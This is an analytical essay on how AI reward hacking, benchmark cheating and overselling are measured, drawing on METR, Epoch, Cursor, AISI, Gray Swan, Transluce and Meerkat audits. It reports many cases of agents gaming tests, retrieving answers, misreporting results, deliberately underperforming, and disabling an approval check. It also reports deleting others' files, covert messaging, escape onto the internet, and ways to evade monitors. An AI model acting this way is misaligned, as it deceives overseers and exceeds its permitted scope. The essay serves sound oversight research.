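It is less clear which change removed the gaming. When the researchers shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the gaming did not return. They did not investigate further because each run took about three days on eight high-end chips. They reran only one of the two reading setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of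 the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model.

Wen's team replied that real evaluators also work with limited information, which has some merit. A 5,000-token passage takes most people about 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators had three. Nobody disputes that they accepted more wrong answers after the model's training. But the 24-point rise is now weak evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. The study better supports the narrower claim that a model that can't find the answer may become more convincing without becoming more accurate when it is trained against a judge who can't check it.

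### Code that passes its tests and code that people would keep

Programming offers a more direct comparison, because reviewers can judge the same code that the tests scored. METR made this comparison in 2025 on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but none of the passing code was ready to be added to the projects. The code typically had the core function right but fell short on documentation, formatting, code quality or the tests expected from contributors.

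In 2026 METR showed AI-written fixes for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, to maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. That figure is adjusted for their inconsistency, since they also rejected some human-written fixes that the projects had accepted.

Little of this looks like gaming. An agent that leaves out the documentation doesn't raise its score, because the tests don't cover documentation. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to review comments. But the comparison does show how much can be wrong with work that passes the tests. If maintainers reject half of all passing work for ordinary reasons, neither the score nor the rejection rate would distinguish a quietly dropped feature from the many other defects.

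### Two research questions and the people who had answered them

In research, even the definition of success is open to argument. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the main question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. The researchers then asked each paper's original authors, who had already spent months on the question, to grade the agent's result as they would a conference submission.

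One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble a tabular model's training data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and GPUs for experiments. It could also use three outside AI reviewing tools and an AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper.

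The agents did all the engineering, including literature searches, repairs to crashed machines and hundreds of experiments. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the first, found its choice of methods bizarre. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, said the agent had made "a huge leap" in concluding that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

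Both agents started with ideas that the reviewers considered reasonable, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them within a day. When the AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Each agent left more than half of its budget unspent. In a further run on the second question, GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, made most of the same mistakes, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

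Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, although the agents' behavior might look like the overselling that other people report. The agents began with marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence didn't support them. They also reported that their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Subagents (copies that the main agent had given part of the work) made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case, as instructed.

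Their finding depends partly on their definition of reward hacking, which covered only work that deceives a checker into rewarding an attractive but unsupported result. Some of their collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was close to reward hacking, since it is an easy way to finish a paper. The agents may also have favoured lenient reviews. One outside tool was much more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it prominently in their final reports.

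Reviewers who know the question less well may be easier to satisfy. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper automatically. Three failed before producing a paper. The fourth produced one that passed both human and AI review and was accepted at Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, so one acceptance is weak evidence of how often a system does good work.

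### When the write-up claims more than the experiment found

A test by the research group Epoch AI had a number to check the agents' claims against. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The score is the share of the human method's improvement that the AI's method achieves:

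share = (AI method − starting point) / (human method − starting point).

For example, if the human method raised a model's performance from 50 to 60 points, an AI method that reached 51.5 would score 15 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15 percent after experiments that cost thousands of dollars, and Claude Fable 5 scored 2 percent. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the test, which was easier for them because they already had information about the human method.

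The write-ups by the models overstated what the models had achieved. Owen and Bye (2026), summarising the results for Epoch's newsletter, answered the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Anyone who read only the write-ups would have overrated the methods, and it took a separate measurement to correct that impression.

It is hard to say why Epoch's models oversold their results when Kirgis's agents mostly didn't. Kirgis's team told the main agent to double-check its subagents' work and supplied a reviewer that kept rejecting the paper, both of which may have led the agents to claim less. The models also differed, and Epoch has tested only one human method so far.

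### An account from one heavy user

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives the fullest description of overselling in his April 2026 essay, the one that describes the unconverted codebase. The essay draws mainly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often in long runs without supervision, and Greenblatt expects much less overselling in ordinary programming sessions. He says many of his explanations are guesses, but he checked a lot of work that looked finished and gives enough detail for readers to disagree with him.

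On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly stopped early and said it was done. It usually skipped the tricky parts whose absence was hard to see. Its report might contain a long list of completed items with check marks and nothing about the rest. When Greenblatt asked it to reproduce a published experiment and try some extensions, it left out substantial parts without saying so.

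Greenblatt could usually get the truth by asking for it. In one project, agents built a set of questions that were supposed to need several steps of reasoning, but each question contained the answer to one of the steps. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw. Another time, a model ran a script to set up new computers, saw error messages, and reported that the task was complete. He found out when he tried to use the machines.

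AI reviewers helped, but the work they reviewed often persuaded them. When told that something was missing, an agent might say it had left that for future work, or claim to be short of time when it had no deadline, and the reviewer would accept the excuse. Agents that could launch their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Occasionally a reviewer missed the exact kind of cheating Greenblatt had told it to look for. Reviewers' ratings could also be a poor guide to progress, because runs that cheated and exaggerated looked better while achieving less.

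In one case he had several agents working separately to raise a score, and asked another model to merge their approaches, one of which was blatantly cheating. A careful reader could have worked this out from the merging model's summary, but the summary did not state it explicitly, and he spent time tuning the combination before he noticed. When he asked, the model immediately told him about the cheating.

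He tried checklists, separate reviewers, and a rule that the agent could stop only after writing that the task was thoroughly complete. Agents sometimes wrote this when it was false. He estimates that measures tailored to his own projects solved about 80 percent of one problem and half of another, but they also slowed the work.

### Why leaving something out can pay

Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to look as if it has done well, sometimes at the expense of doing well. He blames this mainly on weak grading of hard-to-check tasks during training, because a model can often silently skip a difficult part without being noticed, whereas attempting it may lead to visible failure.

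A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model succeeds at the hard part with probability s, and the grader deducts c points for a failed attempt. Suppose it also deducts c points for an omission, but notices only a share m of omissions. Trying then costs (1 − s)c on average and silently skipping costs mc, so skipping pays when

m < 1 − s.

If the model succeeds at a hard part 40 percent of the time, skipping it silently scores better on average than attempting it, unless the grader notices at least 60 percent of omissions. Admitting the omission scores worse than either, because the grader then always notices it. Training with such a grader would favour skipping hard parts without saying so, even if no model ever reasoned about the grader.

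If the same model later succeeds 90 percent of the time, trying is better than omitting the work as long as the grader notices more than 10 percent of omissions. So greater skill can remove the incentive to omit work on a given task even if grading doesn't improve. The incentive returns on harder tasks, where the model again fails often and the grader probably notices fewer omissions. This fits Greenblatt's impression that the behaviour is most common when he pushes models near their limits.

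Greenblatt thinks subtle gaming will be substantially harder to fix than flagrant cheating. A developer who sees an agent overwrite a test knows what to penalise. An incomplete job with a rosy summary is easier to miss, and a developer who notices it may not be sure whether it was gaming or a mistake. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought AI development might be heading for what he calls "Hackistan", with a lot of flagrant gaming that people could often detect afterwards. By April 2026 he considered "Slopolis" more likely, in which even very capable systems produce poor work that looks good on tasks that are hard to check.

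His predictions for the near future are more optimistic. He saw about a 70 percent chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced by April 2027, and about a 45 percent chance that they would be almost completely gone. Both figures are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He was less sure of a reduction in overselling than in agents stopping for no good reason. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree.

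### Gaming or lack of skill

Greenblatt himself raises the objection that all these models may simply be bad at the work. A model that doesn't understand a constraint will relax it, and a model with poor judgement will overrate its weak experiment. If that fully explains the behaviour, general progress will fix it, and a monitor for gaming would have nothing to detect. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint in *Position*, arguing that vague concepts, fragile datasets and a lack of experiments on causes have led researchers who study deception, flattery and similar behaviour to read too much into what models do.

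Kirgis's agents are the clearest case for the objection. They did poor research, but they said their papers were not good enough, and they stopped with money left that could have paid for better experiments. An agent trying to get a high score would hardly have submitted a paper that its own reviewer kept rejecting.

The flawed dataset is harder to explain that way, because a model that names the problem as soon as someone asks has the skill to recognise it. It may have known all along and kept quiet, or it may have looked properly only when asked. Greenblatt doubts that Opus 4.5 understands itself well enough for its own explanation to settle which. The question can also suggest to the model that a problem exists. He once asked a model to look for issues in something that had none, and it kept asking him where the problem was. A fair test would also ask about sound work and count how often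 the model "admits" to flaws there. If it reports problems in 90 percent of flawed datasets and 85 percent of sound ones, its admissions are very weak evidence that it recognised a real flaw.

Errors that consistently make the results look better are another sign, since honest mistakes ought to fall in both directions. If 18 of 20 errors in an agent's reports were in its favour, chance would be a poor explanation, because 20 tosses of a fair coin give 18 or more heads only about once in 5,000 tries. But reviewers who look only at accepted work will see this pattern even when the agent is honest. Suppose an agent misreads its results at random, overstating 10 in 100 and understating another 10. If the overstated results pass the check and the understated ones fail, every error reviewers find will be in the agent's favour. Reviewers would also have to examine rejected work to distinguish this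 from gaming, and they seldom have a reason to do so.

Comparing how agents respond to different checkers is more informative. Greenblatt noticed that agents made excuses to AI reviewers but took action when a human user hinted that something was missing. The missing part was equally hard in both cases, so lack of skill can't explain the difference. The agents may still have simply been obeying the user, because developers train models to prioritize a user's requests over another program's. An experiment could settle more of this by telling some agents that a reviewer will examine all of the work and others that it will read only the summary. If the hard parts go missing mainly in the second group, the agents had the ability to do them. Højmark and colleagues ran a similar experiment on beliefs about graders, but it used short programming tasks, not research.

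Lack of ability and gaming can also occur together, as they did in Wen's reading task. The model was given too little of the story to answer correctly. It then invented evidence for whichever answer it gave, and training had made that evidence more convincing. In the omission formula, too, silence is advantageous because the success rate is low.

### What expert verdicts cost, and how far experts agree

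Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of human work to get yes-or-no verdicts on short answers. An expert needs days to review a research paper, so Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. The reviewers' detailed reasons are more useful than the two rejections, which don't establish much about how often such agents fail. An agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four.

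Epoch has tried to apply the same idea to more kinds of work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65 percent. This too was more work than running a standard benchmark, and such verdicts soon go out of date. Writing for METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

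Experts also disagree with one another. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis's two reviewers were confident and gave scores far below the acceptance threshold, so this kind of disagreement probably doesn't undermine their verdicts. It would matter for a borderline paper, and a system that gamed its reviewers well would produce papers that were at least borderline. Kirgis's co-authors also disagreed, after reading the same logs, about whether the agents had lacked creativity or judgement, or had stuck to an early conclusion.

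The reviewers were also not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Several leading members of Kirgis's team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced both the design and the interpretation. The team surveyed twelve collaborators before sharing any results, partly to bring out other views. Of the eleven who answered the relevant questions, seven expected the agent to cherry-pick its results and four expected it to misreport an experiment. Going by the logs, the agent did not cherry-pick.

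Expert reviewers also can't count the cases that fool them. Developers usually discover a bad proxy by reading a few outputs and noticing that they are poor. Wen and colleagues warn that this stops working once the outputs are convincing enough to mislead people, and say they might be misled too.

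## Counts and incidents from evaluations and products

Companies and outside testers have counted gaming across thousands of runs, far more than an expert could read closely. Their counts include only the cases that some method noticed. If a share g of runs contains gaming and the method catches a share q of it, the published rate, after people have thrown out the false alarms, is roughly

rate = g × q.

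A detected gaming rate of 2 percent could mean that a system games in 2.5 percent of runs and the method catches 80 percent of those cases, or that it games in 20 percent of runs and the method catches 10 percent.

### METR's figures for o3

In 2025 METR found that an early version of o3 gamed its task in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks, and in at least 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, the model eventually cheated in every run.

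METR suggests several reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench the model could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. The tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different software.

METR also searched for cheating differently on the two benchmarks. Many HCAST tasks are scored only as pass or fail, so cheating on them can't show up as an abnormally high score. For HCAST, METR relied on an AI monitor that it described as crude. On RE-Bench, it first looked for abnormally high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. Reading the runs turned up far more cases, because many attempts at cheating had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. Some of the 43-fold difference may therefore reflect how hard METR looked. When it tried both methods on the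 same runs of an older Claude model, each missed cases that the other found.

On one task, telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR added various instructions to the prompt and ran the model 20 times with each. o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 80 percent when METR asked it not to cheat, 95 percent when METR asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended, and 70 percent when METR presented the work as a contribution to Alzheimer's research. With 20 runs per prompt, differences of this size could easily be chance. On another task, METR showed o3 its own plan to cheat and asked ten times whether it matched the user's intention. The model answered "no" every time.

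METR also had people attempt its tasks and paid them more for better scores. It knew of only one case of a person cheating in this way, although people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

### A result that cheating made unusable

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. The cheating was common enough to make the measurement unreliable. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the evaluation or used a strategy that the task prohibited. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

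METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
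| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide.

Even the first row holds only if METR found the cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it usually looks for cheating. Each model makes six attempts at every task, about 1,000 runs in all. AI models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flags. If a model cheats successfully and the run isn't flagged, the run counts as a success, so undetected gaming raises the estimate.

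### Fixes that an agent looked up

The highest rate for a single kind of gaming comes from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's June 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real bugs that programmers have since fixed. An agent with internet access can sometimes find the published fix and copy it.

Cursor built an AI auditor to check whether Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, had retrieved the known answer in 731 runs. The auditor received the problem and the full record of each run, but not whether the solution had passed. It flagged 63 percent of the successful runs as having retrieved the answer. In 57 percent of all runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 percent, it searched the project's stored history for the later change that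 fixed the bug.

This gaming would be hard to spot in the finished code, which closely matches what human experts wrote, but it is obvious in the record of the agent's actions because the agent has to run a command to fetch the answer.

Cursor then repeated the benchmark with the project history removed and internet access restricted, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. If the model could not have solved any of the bugs whose fixes it retrieved, its score would have fallen by 63 percent, to about 32 percent. So it could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those bugs without retrieving the fixes.

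The restrictions also blocked legitimate uses of the web, so the fall of 14 points doesn't measure gaming alone. But it doesn't depend on the auditor's judgement. The fall varied greatly between models. It was less than 1 point for the older Opus 4.6 and 20.7 points for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, and it was generally smaller for GPT models than for the newer Claude models. Jain notes that the fall also depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

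Whether looking up a fix counts as cheating depends on what the score is for. A programmer who found that somebody had already fixed a bug would normally use the fix. Jain accepts that some tests should allow this, and objects only when people read the score as measuring the ability to solve bugs.

### Why published rates differ so much

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a broader definition. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any shortcut a model takes to its goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In the tasks, a model must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the web for solutions or attacking the machine that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety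 institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1 percent.

AISI calls its figures lower bounds because its AI monitor may miss cases. Asking the models about their cheating did not help much, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention it in their chain of thought. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats.

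The widest range of rates comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched publicly in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8 percent. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, had rates of 8.0 and 18.6 percent.

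Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This would not count as cheating in Cursor's audit, which checked only whether the agent had retrieved an answer.

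Models that behave very differently can also have the same average cheating rate over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4 percent, and so would a model that cheated in one of every 25 runs of each scenario.

| Count | What counts as cheating | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, o3 on HCAST | Exploiting the scoring or set-up, even unsuccessfully | All runs | 0.7% |
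| METR, o3 on RE-Bench | The same | All runs | Over 30% |
| Jain, Opus 4.8 | Retrieving the known fix | Successful runs | 63% |
| AISI, GPT-5.4 | Leaving the task's scope or breaking its rules | All runs | 14.1% |
| Gray Swan, 20 models | Tampering, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | Runs, averaged over scenarios | 0.8–62.8% |

These methods would give different rates even on identical runs. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes 50, half of them by cheating. It also tries to cheat on 15 of the tasks it fails. It has cheated in 40 percent of all runs and 50 percent of successful runs, but a search of only the high-scoring runs would find at most 25 cases. In practice, the tasks, prompts and monitors differ too. The figures in the table therefore cannot establish that Opus 4.8 cheats more readily than o3 did, or that GPT-5.4 cheats less.

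*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in a benchmark of command-line tasks so that software can detect their use automatically. This removes one source of disagreement, because the count doesn't rely on an AI judge or a human reader. However, it covers only the planted exploits, and a model may use others instead.

### Ordinary coding sessions

In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce looked for behaviour related to benchmark gaming in about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff's use of coding agents. It searched for overselling and for what it calls monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. In the public sessions, it found severe overselling in 1.8 percent and severe monitor evasion in 1.9 percent. Rogero notes that less serious cases were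 considerably more common.

Transluce built a separate AI judge for each behaviour, in four steps:

1. An AI model turned a rough description and some annotated examples into detailed instructions, which the researchers revised by hand.
2. The researchers ran the judge on 100 random sessions, checked cases that it had called severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set of their own labels.
3. A second AI model argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the instructions again.
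4. Claude Opus 5 applied the final instructions.

The judge for overselling compares what the agent told the user with the evidence in the record. It flags a session if a reasonable user would get too favourable an impression and the agent could easily have given an accurate one. For example, an agent oversells if it says that tests passed when it never ran them. A case is severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going into a live product.

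In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about a series of design decisions, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent filled in a specific choice for each question and saved them all as the user's decisions. The user noticed only after seeing decisions they had never been asked about. In a milder, borderline case, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified" although it could not see the page behind the login screen. It had written the link and confirmed that the site had updated, so its claim was probably true.

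Severe monitor evasion could be blatant. One agent needed another person's approval to add its code to a project's main version. It switched off the approval requirement, added the code and switched the requirement back on.

Transluce designed its judges to avoid false alarms in severe cases and told them to treat unclear evidence as no evidence. This was sensible because, when a behaviour is this rare, a few mistakes can greatly distort the measured rate. If a judge wrongly called even 1 percent of clean sessions severe, more than half of the cases behind a measured rate of 1.8 percent would be false positives. This caution probably also caused the judges to miss some real cases.

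Subtle incidents would have been missed most often. Transluce found it harder to detect what an agent had left out than what it had done, because a judge has to check the whole session to confirm that something is missing. For similar reasons, Transluce did not try to measure laziness. Agents sometimes seemed to avoid difficult work or skip an easy check, as in Greenblatt's account of heavy use, but Transluce could seldom prove this from the session alone.

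The 1.9 percent also depends heavily on one user, whose sessions contained almost half of the severe monitor evasion. This may be because that user had written unusually detailed review rules for agents to break. Most sessions have no such rules to evade.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports from users about misbehaving agents, which an AI model sorted into overlapping categories. About 43 percent concern overeager agents and 17 percent destructive actions such as deleting files, compared with 6 percent for reward hacking and 1.2 percent for tampering with tests. Users are more likely to notice a missing folder than a missing test, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often each behavior occurs.

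### Searching many records together

All these audits judge one record at a time. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, presents Meerkat, a tool that searches a whole collection. It groups similar records into clusters, and smaller clusters within those. It then gives an AI agent the records, the clusters and a plain-language description of what to look for. The agent can compare neighbouring records, follow up anything odd and set aside large groups that look harmless. It returns a suspicion score for each record and a list of records that may show a violation when read together.

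Researchers used Meerkat to audit successful runs on CyBench, a benchmark of computer-security puzzles, and confirmed the results by hand. Agents had cheated in 16 of 464 runs, or 3.4 percent, across 13 tasks and four models. Earlier audits had found about a quarter as many cases. One of them, by NIST, found that GPT-5 had solved puzzles with answers from the web three times and o3 once. On another security benchmark, Meerkat found an agent that could not get the real program to run, so it built a fake demonstration that passed the automatic check without attacking anything.

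It is less clear that reading the records together explains the extra cases. An agent that looks up a solution leaves the evidence in its own record, where a monitor reading only that record could find it. Some of the extra cases may come from a stronger model, a broader definition or a different set of runs. On labelled examples of gaming, Stein and colleagues report a consistent improvement over monitors that read one record at a time, but a modest one because those monitors were already fairly good. Comparing records helped much more with detecting misuse spread over many individually harmless conversations. It should help in the same way with subtle gaming that appears only in averages, such as leaving out a rating link more often for angry customers, but they did not test this.

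Meerkat's most striking discovery was that the developers of the top entry on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, had supplied their model with answers. Their software gave the model instruction files, and on two tasks these clearly contained the exact answer. In one run, the agent copied the answer from the file and then "checked" it against the same file. The entry had passed 81.8 percent of the tasks. When Stein and colleagues replaced the results of every run that mentioned such files with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the score fell to 71.7 percent and the entry dropped from first place to 14th.

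An agent can also make this kind of search harder. In a test on records of a hacking campaign, Stein and colleagues added text that scattered the related records across different clusters. Meerkat's accuracy then fell nearly to that of random ranking. The attack required access to the model that groups the records, which an ordinary agent would not have.

### How people found out

Individual incidents are poor evidence of how common gaming is, but they show which signs people notice. At the coding company Poolside, the sign was a sudden rise in a benchmark score. Adams, Patankar and Martin recount in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* how a model in training jumped by 20 percent on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64 percent, which would have put it ahead of much larger models. Staff were suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not risen, and they soon found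 that the model could read each project's future fixes in the stored history. If the score had risen gradually over several months, they might have taken it for progress.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, after users complained that ChatGPT flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. The update had done well in automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but a trial that measures whether people like the answers can't detect that a model has learned to please them. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and relied on the favorable test and trial results.

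ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which spread in 2026, was much easier to see because anyone can search a set of answers for the word "goblin". The habit began with the reward model for the "Nerdy" persona. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's account, it then spread because OpenAI trained new models on some of the affected models' answers. A reward model that favoured slightly overconfident answers could spread that habit in the same way, but there would be no odd word to search for.

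Claude Mythos hid its unauthorised access to the answers by deliberately giving a worse solution, so neither a high score nor an odd word revealed it. Anthropic disclosed the model's statement of why it held back, which distinguishes the run from an honest, mediocre attempt. Without that statement, a reviewer would have had to notice the unauthorised access and then work out why the answer was no better.

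Cheating that takes no expert to recognise can also stay hidden because nobody is looking. Rogero recounts, from a conference talk on the Hugging Face incident, that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to exchange messages and later with administrator control. OpenAI learned of it only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It repaired the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate. They then broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test.

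METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

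That is reassuring about these 44 cases, but an agent that did erase the evidence would probably not be on the list. METR relied mostly on what companies chose to publish, and says it can't rule out much worse incidents that the companies missed or didn't disclose. It also found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and picked the 18 cases from its own tests in a quick review of the most interesting ones.

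### When visible gaming becomes rarer

Some recent models appear to cheat much less. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48.2 percent of cases when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Faisal reports that the seven models that cheated least on Gray Swan's tracker all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

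The simplest explanation for a fall in measured gaming is that developers have trained their models better and repaired the environments in which models learned to cheat, but the remaining gaming may also have become harder to detect. If a model cheats in 10 percent of runs and evaluators detect 80 percent of those cases, the measured rate is 8 percent. That rate falls to 0.8 percent if the model cheats a tenth as often, or if it cheats just as often and evaluators detect only 8 percent of cases.

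METR took the second possibility seriously in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's overt cheating somewhat reassuring, because a developer that catches and reports such behaviour would probably notice worse tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's reported incidents already included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, but METR says that it changed no conclusions at their request.)

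The argument that visible cheating is good news and its absence may be bad is only useful if some other measurement can show whether the absence is good or bad. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found a possible warning sign in the same model. Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing it down. The first explanation is less convincing because METR saw plenty of reasoning about the evaluation environment in its own runs.

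A trap normally logs every forbidden action. If OpenAI's test does too, weaker detection alone can't easily explain the drop from 48.2 percent to zero, and the drop is good evidence that the model stopped doing what the test measures. But a model that recognises a trap may avoid it and behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI also both designed the test and trained the model.

Cursor's comparison is a better way to catch cheating that a monitor might miss. If a model's score falls when it loses access to the answers, it was benefiting from them, even if it hid this well. A developer could measure this gap for each new model. If the gap shrank along with the number of flagged runs, better behaviour would be the more likely explanation. If flags became rare but the gap stayed at 14 points, the monitor would be missing cheating. The method would fail with a model that deliberately held its score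 down, as Claude Mythos did, and testers must also know which opportunity to remove. Jain's figures, from June 2026, also predate GPT-6 Astra and the models that now do best on Gray Swan's tracker.

Overselling doesn't depend on access that developers could remove, and there is no trend to interpret yet. The models in Transluce's study worked on different sessions for different users, so the results can't establish whether newer models oversell less than older ones. To find out, researchers would have to give several generations of models the same tasks and compare each final report with the work behind it.
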